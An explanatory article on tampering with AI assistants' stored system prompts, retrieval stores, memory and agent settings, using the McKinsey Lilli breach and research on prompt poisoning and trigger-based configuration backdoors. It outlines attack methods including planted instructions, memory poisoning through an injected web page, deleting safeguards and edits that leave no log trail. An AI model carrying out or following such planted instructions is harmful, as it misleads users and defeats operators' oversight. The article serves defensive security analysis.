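# Tampering with system prompts, retrieval stores and agent configurations

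## What an AI system reads before it answers, and what tampering means

A language model turns input text into output text using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and a company that builds an assistant on a model usually doesn't change them. Instead, the company writes standing instructions for the assistant, connects it to documents, gives it tools and decides what it may do without asking. All of this is stored outside the model in ordinary files and databases, and software sends the relevant parts to the model with every request. Anyone who can write to those files and databases can therefore change what the assistant tells people and does for them, without changing the weights.

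Tampering is an unauthorised change to that stored material: the prompts, the documents the system searches, the notes it keeps between sessions, or the settings of its tools and permissions. The effect of a change depends on which item the attacker alters and how the software uses it. This is easiest to see by following a single request.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a furniture retailer runs an assistant for its service staff, and an employee asks whether a customer can still return a sofa after three weeks. The model was not trained on the retailer's returns policy, so the harness has to supply it. The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tools and applies its permissions.

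The harness first loads the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator (here the retailer) places before every conversation. The instructions might limit the assistant to questions about orders and require a manager's approval for large refunds. They are usually stored in a database row, which lets staff edit them from an admin page, or in a text file beside the application's code. The next section discusses the case of McKinsey's assistant Lilli, which involves prompts stored in a database.

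The assistant then reads its memory, which consists of notes it saved in earlier sessions, such as a note that this employee works in the Leeds branch. Memory may be a database row for each user or a plain file on disk.

The returns policy itself comes from the retrieval store, the indexed documents from which the system fetches passages to add to the prompt. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The store is typically a vector index, which keeps each passage alongside a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The harness converts the question into the same kind of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. The passages are copies of documents kept elsewhere, such as on a shared drive, so someone could alter either the copy or the original.

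An assistant that can use tools, for example to look up an order or send an email, is an agent. The harness adds a plain-language description of each tool. Some descriptions are part of the harness's code. Others come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. A settings file lists the servers to connect to. An agent may also have skills, which are installable packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that it loads for a particular kind of task.

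The permissions work differently because they constrain the harness as well as inform the model. According to Anthropic, the settings files for its coding agent, Claude Code, determine what the agent can run without asking and which files it cannot read, among other things. Claude Code enforces the permission rules itself. Anthropic explains that text in the prompt affects what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows. Settings can also define hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session. An agent's configuration consists of the files and settings that determine its instructions, tools, permissions and connections.

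The harness now joins the text parts to the employee's question and calls the model. The full text the model receives for one request is the effective prompt. It isn't stored in any single file, and it is lost after the request unless the harness logs it. The model replies with an answer or a tool call. If it replies with a tool call, the harness checks the permissions, runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

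OpenAI has published a real version of this sequence. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, puts its prompt together:

| Part of the prompt, in order | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| System message | OpenAI's server |
| Tool list | Codex itself, OpenAI's interface, and MCP servers named in the user's `config.toml` |
| Base instructions | A file named in `config.toml`, or else text bundled with Codex |
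| Permissions text (developer role) | Templates bundled with Codex |
| Extra instructions (developer role, optional) | `config.toml` |
| User instructions (user role, optional) | Several files, with the more specific text later |
| Current folder and shell (user role) | The machine Codex runs on |
| The request (user role) | The user |

The roles are labels that indicate how much weight each part of the prompt should have. Anyone who can write to the settings file, `config.toml`, can replace the base instructions, add text at the developer level, connect new tools and change the server to which Codex sends its requests. Some of the prompt can also change without an edit to any local file, because an MCP server can alter its list of tools during a conversation. The permissions text describes a sandbox (limits on files and network access) that covers only Codex's own shell tool. Bolin notes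 that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

Other harnesses read from places that few operators would think to list. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12 of them, including Codex and Claude Code, and described every source by its content, role and scope. Scope means whether the source applies to one session, one project or everything the user does on that machine. Many of the sources are instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent loads and follows when it starts in a folder. Claude Code also placed a code repository's five most recent commit messages in its highest-ranking role, and seven of the 12 harnesses placed the names and descriptions of skills in theirs.

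### Why a planted instruction passes for a real one

The model receives all of this as what *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls "a single continuous stream of tokens" (a token is a word or piece of a word). Tags in the stream mark where each role begins and ends. The application sets those roles from outside. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, an instruction gets its authority from the message that contains it.

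Now suppose someone edits the database row to add a sentence to the retailer's system prompt. The harness copies the row into the message as usual, so the new sentence arrives under the same label as the old ones. The tokens carry no provenance, meaning a record of where an instruction came from, who wrote it and when. The model also has no baseline, a recorded known-good state, to compare its instructions with. Any such checks happen in the software and the organisation around the model.

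Developers have good reasons to train models to rank the system prompt above user text, so simply making models trust it less would be a mistake. A retailer needs rules that a customer cannot cancel by asking, and a safety policy is of little use if the next message can overrule it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) compares the operator to a relatively trusted employer, whose reasonable instructions a new employee follows without being given reasons. Its example is an airline that forbids its assistant to discuss the weather, presumably so that nobody mistakes a remark about storms for advice on delays. Users get somewhat less latitude by default. The model should treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information, which it should take into account but need not obey.

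OpenAI ranks messages in the order system, developer, user, tool. (In its scheme only OpenAI writes system messages, so an operator's system prompt, in the sense used here, normally sits at the developer level.) Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the ranking an exact form. Start with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and go down the roles from the top. Each role i allows some set of responses, Cᵢ. Then

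Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

A lower-ranking instruction therefore counts only where it is compatible with everything above it. Suppose the real returns policy allows 30 days, but the planted sentence instructs the assistant to say 14. The developer step leaves only responses that say 14. If the employee then insists on the figure in the policy document, none of those responses satisfies the request, so the rule discards it. A model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will keep giving the employee the wrong figure.

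Training makes models better at following the ranking of instructions. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini on tasks in which a second model repeatedly wrote low-ranking messages meant to break a high-ranking rule, and a short program checked whether the rule had been kept. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Raters preferred its ordinary chat answers to those of an older model slightly less often than before. The training helps against hostile users and web pages, but not against a hostile edit to the system prompt, because the edit has the system prompt's authority. A model with stricter training would probably follow such an edit more firmly, though this is an inference, not a measurement.

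The system prompt has limited authority over the model. OpenAI sets some rules that no message can override, and Anthropic wants its model to give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harmful an instruction could be. A planted instruction to do something flagrant may therefore fail, but a wrong number of days or a preference for one supplier looks like any other business decision. A later section covers experiments on how well altered prompts work. The published rules for models are also only part of the defence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that they describe the model and not the whole product, which has separate layers for memory, monitoring and policy enforcement.

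### Why an unauthorised write is an integrity failure

Information security traditionally protects confidentiality, availability and integrity. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on who can access and disclose information, availability as timely and reliable access to it, and integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction. Integrity includes authenticity (the information is genuine) and non-repudiation (its producer cannot later deny having produced it). NIST's glossary entry *integrity* takes the wording of that definition of integrity from a US federal statute.

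An attacker can violate integrity without reading any data. Someone who uses a faulty admin form to change the returns period from 30 days to 14 need never see a customer record, and the assistant keeps running normally. Confidentiality and availability are intact, but every answer about the returns period is wrong. Cawthra and colleagues also count unauthorised insertion and deletion as integrity attacks. For an assistant, an attacker could insert a false document into the retrieval store or delete the line that requires a manager's approval. Non-repudiation also matters, because a team that cannot establish who last changed its system prompt has an integrity weakness even before anyone exploits it.

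Honest mistakes can damage integrity too, but an employee who mistypes the policy while doing their job has not tampered with it. An employee who is allowed to edit the prompt does tamper with it if they secretly change it to favour a relative's firm, because the retailer never authorised that change.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, and three of its techniques cover most of this ground:

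- MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0081) is the alteration of an agent's configuration files. It includes changing the system prompt, replacing knowledge sources, altering the settings of connected tools, and switching off controls such as human approval of risky actions. The change outlasts any single agent and reaches every agent that shares the configuration.
- MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) is the manipulation of the context an agent's model works from, so as to change its responses or actions persistently. An attacker can do this by prompting the model to add something to memory, or through earlier messages in a thread that the model still receives.
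- MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110) is the compromise of tools the agent already uses, whether built in or connected through MCP. The attacker may change a tool's description or parameters, hide extra logic in it or redirect its output.

The boundaries between the three techniques are somewhat unclear. Changing which server a tool connects to falls under the first technique, while changing the tool on that server falls under the third, though the agent's user may see the same result. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, does not yet link any of the three to the kinds of file or system component that a defender would protect.

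### Prompt injection, backdoors in the weights, and a hard case

In prompt injection, hostile instructions reach a model through content it processes, such as a web page or an email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this vulnerability, because a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far and, unlike a database, can't enforce a separation between commands and data.

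Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, so marking the CV as data protects less than it should. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, they measured how strongly a model's internal state treated injected text as coming from the role it imitated. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. A line planted in the system prompt doesn't need to imitate another role, because the model already receives it as part of the system prompt.

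The two also differ in how long they last. Hostile text in a tool's output stays in the agent's context for the session, and Li and colleagues note that it disappears when the agent restarts, unless something has copied it to more permanent storage. Tampering changes an item in storage, and the harness keeps loading that item until someone repairs it.

A backdoor in a model's weights is harder to remove than one in its configuration. An attacker creates a weight backdoor by altering the model itself, usually through its training, so that it misbehaves when a certain trigger appears. Restoring every prompt, document and setting does not remove this behaviour. A configuration backdoor can look identical from outside because it also stays inactive until a chosen condition occurs, but a person can find and delete the tampered instruction or setting that causes it.

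Some cases fall into more than one of these categories. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page, where an attacker has hidden text claiming that the supplier's bank details have changed and telling the agent to remember the new ones. The agent uses its memory tool, and the harness saves the note. A week later, the harness loads the note into a new session, and the agent fills in a payment form with the attacker's account number.

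This is best described as tampering carried out through prompt injection, even though the attacker broke into nothing and the agent was allowed to write to its own memory. As with the employee who favours a relative's firm, that permission did not cover every change, and nobody entitled to decide how the retailer judges its suppliers approved this one. ATLAS classifies it as context poisoning. Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on the agent techniques, lists separate entries for memory, where the change carries into future sessions, and for threads, where it lasts as long as the thread does. A thread can run over several sessions, so whether the effect ends with the session is only a rough test for plain injection.

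The false note also now ranks higher in the prompt than the web page did. In the harnesses that Li and colleagues studied, tool output typically enters the prompt in a low-ranking role and lasts one session, while a project's memory files typically enter in a higher-ranking role and are loaded again after every restart. They built similar working attacks against all 12 harnesses. If the retailer closes the session, the web page is removed but the bank details remain. A review of logins won't reveal the intruder either, because the agent wrote the note from its own account.

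## How tampering differs from a data breach

A single security flaw can let an intruder both copy an assistant's data and rewrite its instructions. Lilli, the internal AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey, had a serious flaw until March 2026. CodeWall, which found it, says an attacker could have used it to do both, so the case allows a direct comparison between stealing data and tampering with a system people rely on.

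### How CodeWall got into Lilli

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023 so that its consultants could search the firm's research, analyse documents and ask a model questions. CodeWall is a start-up that sells automated security testing. Its founder, Paul Price, said he was its only employee, the Financial Times reported in *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March 2026, describes a 28 February attack by an AI agent that started with a domain name and no password.

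The agent first found public documentation for Lilli's API, the set of addresses (endpoints) where other programs send it requests. There were more than 200 endpoints, and 22 accepted requests from anyone. One of the 22 saved users' search queries to the production database. It took requests in JSON, a format that gives every value a field name. The endpoint passed the values to the database safely, as data, but it pasted the field names directly into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Anyone who chose the field names could therefore change the command, a flaw called SQL injection. CodeWall says OWASP ZAP, a widely used scanner, did not find it.

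The database's error messages repeated the field names. The agent used these messages to work out the structure of the command over 15 attempts, until the database returned real data. It then combined the injection with a second flaw, a missing check on who may see which record, to read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall claims "full read and write access to the entire production database" within two hours. Price told The Stack, a technology news site, that the model usage cost $20.

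By CodeWall's count, the agent could reach 46.5 million plain-text chat messages, 57,000 user accounts, records of 728,000 files and 3.68 million document chunks, the passages in Lilli's retrieval store. It also found 95 model configurations. McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the same database, and CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them with one command in one web request, without releasing new software.

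CodeWall says it first emailed McKinsey on 1 March, while a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the alert came at the end of February. CodeWall says that on 2 March McKinsey's head of information security replied and the firm closed the open endpoints, took its development environment offline and blocked the public documentation. CodeWall published its account a week later. In a statement on 11 March, McKinsey (2026) said that it had fixed the problem within hours and that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

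### What CodeWall showed and what it inferred

McKinsey has confirmed a vulnerability but not CodeWall's figures. Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, finds the attack technically plausible but objects that CodeWall blurred the differences between data the agent could have reached, data it read, and data it took away. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, so the figure of 46.5 million messages might refer to messages the agent retrieved or to a count of rows. A row count is quite possible, because one query can return the size of a table without returning any messages. CodeWall says it limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw.

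The two companies' accounts can both be true, as Kiledjian notes. CodeWall reports seeing employee identifiers and search histories, while McKinsey's denial covers client data, which does not include employee identifiers. CodeWall also lists 728,000 files, but it describes only file names and download addresses. The person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the firm stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk". Some later retellings dropped the distinction between these details and the files themselves. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), an article from the business school's Accountable AI Lab, says the agent gained access to 728,000 confidential files.

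The claim about prompts is an inference from the kind of access CodeWall had. Choda (2026), in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, points out that CodeWall does not say it altered any prompt, and found no report of malicious use by anyone else. Reading data through an injected command doesn't prove that an attacker can also change a different table. That depends on whether the database software accepts a second command in the same request and on what the application's account has permission to change. CodeWall published neither detail. Price, the only source for this, told The Stack that McKinsey proofread and amended the post before the two agreed on a publication date. That gives the claim some support, since McKinsey could have objected to it.

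The number of prompts is also uncertain. CodeWall listed "95 configs across 12 model types" among its findings from beyond the database. Wharton and Choda both reported this as 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall may well have found that many, but it didn't say so. It claimed only that anyone could read the 3.68 million document chunks.

McKinsey did not mention prompts in its statement, so it is reasonable to say that CodeWall's test changed nothing, going by the company's own account. This does not settle whether anyone changed a prompt earlier. CodeWall says Lilli had been in production for over two years without McKinsey's own scanners finding the flaw, and a finding about access to client data does not rule out an edit to Lilli's instructions.

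### Theft and tampering compared

| | Stolen data | A tampered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| When harm begins | When someone copies the data, though misuse may come much later | When the harness loads the new text and someone relies on the answer |
| Who bears it | The people and companies that the data describes | Anyone who relies on the answers, including people whose data the system never held |
| What evidence remains | Logs of reads and outgoing traffic; the original data looks the same as before | The new text while it is still there, any record of the write, and the answers |
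| How to measure the loss | Number and sensitivity of the records | Number of affected answers, and what people did because of them |
| What new credentials achieve | They block the old way in but do not bring back the copies | They block the old way in but leave the new text in use |
| What recovery requires | Closing the flaw, replacing exposed secrets, warning people | Closing the flaw, restoring a known-good prompt, checking work done in the meantime |

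Suppose an attacker had used the flaw on 28 February to add a sentence to Lilli's prompt that made it play down one kind of risk in company acquisitions. When McKinsey closed the endpoints on 2 March, the sentence would have stayed in the database, and the harness would have kept loading it through Lilli's own account, which is allowed to read it. Changing passwords would not have helped, because the attacker never used one. The forensics firm could have looked for signs that someone had read client data, correctly found none, and left Lilli giving bad advice.

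The person harmed here might be a client who buys the wrong company, even though nobody has taken that client's data and Lilli may never have held any. Breach response tools mostly count records, which makes them awkward for measuring tampering, and in this case the attacker changed one row. The damage depends on how many people asked about acquisitions while the sentence was in place and how many of them checked the answer elsewhere. A later section explains how to estimate the number of affected answers.

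Defenders can sometimes undo tampering before it does harm. Someone who has copied a database keeps the copy whatever its owner does, but a team that finds a false sentence before the next relevant question can delete it and suffer no harm. CodeWall says that Lilli handles more than 500,000 prompts a month, so the window there would probably be short, though a planted instruction on a rare topic might not affect an answer for weeks. Restoring the prompt may take only minutes if a good copy exists, but it takes longer to find the slides, emails and decisions that the wrong answers have already reached. In addition to the usual incident questions, Wharton suggests asking whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether the organisation needs to validate its outputs again.

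One incident can include both theft and tampering, and each can make the other easier. An attacker who has read a system prompt knows its wording and restrictions, and can write an addition that fits in. CodeWall notes that a changed prompt could instruct the assistant to put confidential information into its answers, which staff might copy into emails to people outside the firm. In that case the attacker steals data through the tampering and no longer needs access to the database.

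### Whether a changed prompt leaves a trace

CodeWall wrote that, unlike a compromised server, "a modified prompt leaves no log trail". The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* repeated a version of this claim and added that nobody would have noticed. Kiledjian calls the claim too absolute, because whether a change leaves a trail depends on the database's audit logging, on whether the operator keeps versions of its configuration, and on monitoring for anomalies. Kiledjian is right, and following the single web request that CodeWall described can give a more specific answer.

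The web server would normally log the time of the request, the endpoint and the sender's network address, but usually not the body of the request, which contains the field names. The 15 earlier attempts caused database errors, which many applications log. An investigator might therefore see that somebody had been probing the search endpoint, but not what they changed.

A relational database also writes each change to a transaction log so that it can recover after a crash. This log would contain the edit, but the database normally reuses the space soon afterwards unless the operator archives the log. Audit logging, which keeps a longer record of commands, is a separate feature that several common databases leave off by default. If McKinsey had switched it on, the log would show the edit under the application's account, because an injected command runs under that account. The entry would look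 odd only to someone who knew that the search feature does not need to edit prompts.

Versioning helps if it records changes made directly in the database. Many applications save the old text whenever staff edit a prompt in the admin page. An injected database command bypasses that page, so the history would show no edit, and the current prompt would not match the last saved version. A database trigger that copies the old row on every change would catch the edit. But if the application's account can also write to the history table, the attacker can edit the history too.

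Backups can reveal tampering even if nobody expected it. A team can compare the last two nightly backups to see whether the prompt changed, though not who changed it. This comparison misses an attacker who alters the prompt in the morning and restores it before that night's backup, but a log of effective prompts would catch the change.

CodeWall's claim is therefore true of any operator that has none of these records, and there may be many. The edit would also not appear where teams look for software changes, such as deployment logs or monitors that watch program files. McKinsey has not published which records it kept for Lilli, so nobody outside the firm can say whether an edit would have left a trace there. A later section covers the use of audit logs to detect tampering as it happens.

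### When the law requires notice

Breach-notification law developed around personal data, which limits how much tampering it covers. The main European rule, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it. *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, calls unauthorised or accidental alteration of personal data an integrity breach. An attacker can therefore cause a notifiable breach by altering personal data without copying any of it.

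Altering material counts as a personal data breach only if the material is personal data. The furniture retailer's returns period is not about any identifiable person, so changing it from 30 days to 14 is a security incident but not, by itself, a personal data breach. The EDPB explicitly treats personal data breaches as one type of security incident.

The same attack can still fall under the GDPR for other reasons. The intruder may have read customer records before reaching the prompt. The new instruction may cause the assistant to overwrite customers' addresses or show one customer's order to another, and the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach covers a breach of security "leading to" such a result. An attacker who edits a note in the assistant's memory about which branch an employee works in alters personal data directly.

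A harder case is a recruitment assistant whose prompt has been tampered with so that it marks down applicants from one town. The stored applications are unchanged, but the system now scores real people unfairly. Under the EDPB's guidelines, unlawful processing may include any form of processing that violates the GDPR, so a lawyer could argue that this is a breach. But the definition of a breach lists specific results, and a new, wrong score is not clearly an alteration of existing data. An organisation in this position would be wise to take legal advice early, especially as other parts of the GDPR apply to unfair processing whether or not there was a breach.

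An organisation must record every personal data breach, even if it notifies no one. It must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless a risk to people's rights and freedoms is unlikely. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Failure to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. These duties can apply even when no data is stolen. In an example from the EDPB's short guide, *Personal data breaches* (2025), ransomware encrypts a hospital's data, the logs show that the attacker took none of it, and backups restore it within days. The hospital must still notify both the authority and the patients, because it had to cancel or postpone operations.

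For Lilli, the more likely trigger would be the exposure of user accounts and search histories. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's disclosure policy amounted to explicit authorisation for the test, but Kiledjian doubts that such a policy permits anyone to go through a production database. If the access was unauthorised, it was a confidentiality breach wherever the GDPR applies to those records, although a researcher's prompt reporting might lower the risk. McKinsey did not mention notification in its statement. A hypothetical edit to the acquisitions advice would add nothing to these duties, because the affected client is a company and the GDPR protects individuals.

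The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on simpler data protection and cyber reporting rules. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the proposal would lengthen deadlines and revise which breaches organisations must notify, but that no obligation has changed yet. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states also want to keep the existing definition of personal data in their negotiations with the European Parliament. A returns policy would therefore still not count as personal data.

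Every US state has its own data breach law, and most are narrower than the GDPR. California's (Civil Code section 1798.82) is typical. It applies when someone acquires computerised data without authorisation and so compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information, which mainly means a name together with an item such as a social security number, a driving licence number or medical information. New York's law also covers unauthorised access without acquisition. The word "integrity" appears in both laws, but only as something compromised by acquiring or accessing the data. An intruder who rewrites a prompt that contains no such items triggers neither law. The chat messages in Lilli may contain them, since people type all sorts of things into a chat, and a firm would have to search the messages to find out.

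Rules for particular sectors can apply even when no personal data is involved. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers organisations such as energy suppliers and hospitals, counts any event that compromises the integrity of data or services as an incident, and requires those organisations to report significant incidents. Contracts with clients may contain similar duties, which for a consultancy could matter more than any statute.

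The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing tampering directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Rewriting a system's prompt fits that description well, although "third parties" may exclude an employee who abuses their own access. The article governs how systems are built and does not require anyone to disclose an attack. A separate article requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health.

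None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending regulation published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, with a final deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. Technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) counts one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. An internal research assistant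 like Lilli would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

### Whether this is just ordinary application security

Several commentators think CodeWall's framing overemphasizes the AI. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, describes the attack as a familiar chain of exposed endpoints, missing authentication and unsafe database commands that happened to end at an AI system. Kiledjian similarly calls it a conventional failure with AI-specific consequences. All of these writers have at least a professional interest in the matter. CodeWall, for example, sells attacks by AI agents, and D'Angelo co-founded Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications.

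The objection is correct about how the agent got in, since nobody tricked a model. Requiring a login on the 22 endpoints would have kept anonymous callers out, and fixing how one endpoint built its commands would have removed the injection flaw. Choda adds that the injection could not have altered the prompts if the search feature's database account had lacked permission to edit them. A defender who neglects these measures to buy something labelled AI security has probably made a mistake.

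Traditional security frameworks already cover silent changes to how Lilli responds, under the category of integrity. Attackers were altering prices and payment details in databases long before language models existed. Ordinary software also keeps some of its behaviour in database rows, such as the settings that switch a feature on or off. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, was therefore exaggerating when he said, as quoted in The Stack, that these frameworks have no category for such changes.

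D'Angelo accepts, however, that the consequences differ when prompts and retrieval settings are database rows that an application can edit, because someone who can write to the database can then change the model's behaviour without releasing code. An accountant can check a payment record, which has a fixed format, against a bank statement, but a prompt is free text that may affect answers on any subject, and there is usually no second record of what those answers should have been. Software teams commonly review code before release, but edits to a prompt stored in a database can bypass that review, even when an honest employee makes them.

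Application security also covers only some of the ways an attacker can tamper with a system. In the earlier example of the supplier's web page, the agent saved the attacker's bank details to its own memory, using a permission it was supposed to have. A test like the one CodeWall ran on Lilli could find every open endpoint and unsafe command in the agent's system and still miss this problem.

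## What an altered system prompt can do

CodeWall's claim about Lilli goes no further than an attacker being able to write to the system prompt. The damage depends on what the attacker writes and how reliably the model follows it. An assessment should cover four kinds of effect: worse or biased answers, missing safeguards, confidential data in answers, and behaviour that changes only under certain conditions. One edit can cause several of these.

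### Worse answers, missing safeguards and leaked data

The wrong returns period in the furniture retailer's prompt leads to a worse answer, which anyone who knows the policy can spot. Bias is harder to see because a single recommendation of one supplier over another may be reasonable, and the pattern appears only across many answers. Crude edits tend to be easy to notice, as when xAI's chatbot Grok began raising South African racial politics in unrelated conversations in May 2025 (covered in a later section).

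An attacker who can edit the system prompt can remove any safeguard that exists only as text in it. If the attacker deletes the line that requires a manager's approval for large refunds, the assistant no longer has an instruction to ask for approval. If the refund tool itself rejects large amounts without a manager's code, the same deletion may confuse some conversations but cause no improper payments. Deletions are hard for a reviewer to spot because every remaining sentence is genuine, and only comparison with an earlier copy shows what is missing. An attacker can also weaken a safeguard by adding text, such as a statement that staff have already checked every user's identity.

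Leaks through answers need more than a hostile instruction. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists five conditions that must all hold: the system can reach a secret, the trigger occurs, the system has the authority to act, a permitted route leads out, and somebody at the other end can receive or decode the result. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. (If the planted instruction applies all the time, the second condition always holds.)

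An attacker can collect data from a public assistant through the chat window by posing as a customer. Outsiders can't read an internal assistant's answers, so the attacker depends on staff copying an answer into an email, or on a less visible route. Matsuoka mentions chat software that automatically loads remote links in an answer, and information encoded in ordinary-looking text. A reviewer who reads only the visible words could miss both.

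The first condition is usually the easiest for an operator to control. If the retailer's harness loads only the signed-in customer's orders, no wording in the prompt can make the assistant reveal another customer's. If the harness instead gives the model a tool that can search all orders, and only the prompt limits it to that customer's, one edit can remove the limit.

### What Guo and Cai tested

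*System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) studies altered system prompts as an attack separate from prompt injection by users. Its four strategies use three kinds of planted material. The first is a direct instruction to answer wrongly. The second is false examples that pair questions with wrong answers, a pattern the model continues. The third is examples of step-by-step reasoning that contain a mistake for the model to copy.

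Guo and Cai tested these attacks on mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and language processing tasks, using both ordinary generative models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The attacks worked across these tasks and on both kinds of model, without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). They also worked when the user's own prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which matters for an operator who hopes that careful users will compensate for a bad system prompt. Guo and Cai found that a poisoned system prompt substantially reduced the usual benefit of both step-by-step reasoning and retrieval.

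Sample questions and answers deserve particular attention in a review. Many operators include them in their prompts to show the model the style they want. A reviewer looking for suspicious commands could easily miss a wrong sum in the fourth sample answer, because the sum isn't an instruction.

The study is a proof of concept and can't support an estimate of risk, such as how often a planted example will mislead a given assistant. Newer models have superseded the ones it used, and Guo and Cai graded effectiveness in three levels without giving success rates. The May 2025 text has been the current version again since October 2025.

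Their formal definition raises a separate problem. In simplified notation, let f(s, u) be the model's response to system prompt s and user prompt u. Poisoning means replacing s with a modified prompt s′ so that

f(s′, u) ≠ f(s, u).

A difference in the model's responses can describe the effect of a known attack, but it is a poor test for tampering because harmless edits and chance can also produce one. When the retailer's own staff correct a spelling mistake in the prompt, the next answer may be worded differently. Responses to the same request can differ even when nobody has changed anything, because models usually choose each token partly at random.

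Defining tampering as an unauthorised change to the prompt correctly excludes staff corrections and includes an unauthorised sentence that has not yet affected any answer. Because a model's answers also vary at random, the assessor measures a change's effect by sending each question many times under both prompts and comparing how often a given answer appears. The assessor checks the change records separately to see whether the change was authorised, since an authorised change may also alter the answers.

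### Behaviour that changes only under a trigger

Matsuoka gives a formula that covers configuration backdoors, the planted instructions or settings that wait for a trigger, along with several related cases:

p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1

p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

The left side is the probability that the system produces a particular output or action, a, given everything that feeds into it. The system follows a malicious pattern of behaviour (p_mal) when the trigger is present and a benign one (p_benign) otherwise.

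Suppose the furniture retailer also has a purchasing assistant, which compares suppliers' quotes and recommends one. Somebody adds a sentence to its system prompt that favours a certain fabric supplier, but only for orders above £10,000. The symbols then have these meanings:

| Symbol | General meaning | In the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights | Unchanged |
| x | The current input | An employee asks which supplier to use |
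| e | Surrounding material, such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents | The suppliers' quotes |
| m | Persistent memory or configuration | The stored system prompt, including the planted sentence |
| h | The state and rules of the harness | The software that builds the prompt, and any spending limit it enforces |
| a | The output or action | The recommendation |
| T | A test that gives 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not | 1 if the order is above £10,000 |

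(One could also count the system prompt as part of h, since Matsuoka groups startup prompts with the harness elsewhere. The result is the same.)

When an employee asks about an £800 order, the assistant compares the quotes honestly and recommends the cheapest suitable one. For another employee's £12,000 order, it recommends the favoured supplier, whose quote is £600 higher, and mentions that supplier's reliable deliveries. Nothing in that answer is obviously wrong. If the retailer places 15 such orders a month, it overpays by £9,000 each month, and most employees who use the assistant never see it misbehave.

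The attacker doesn't have to send the trigger, because it occurs in ordinary business. The threshold also makes the trigger less likely to come up in testing, since people who try out a purchasing assistant tend to use small sample orders. A later section covers how likely a test is to hit a trigger.

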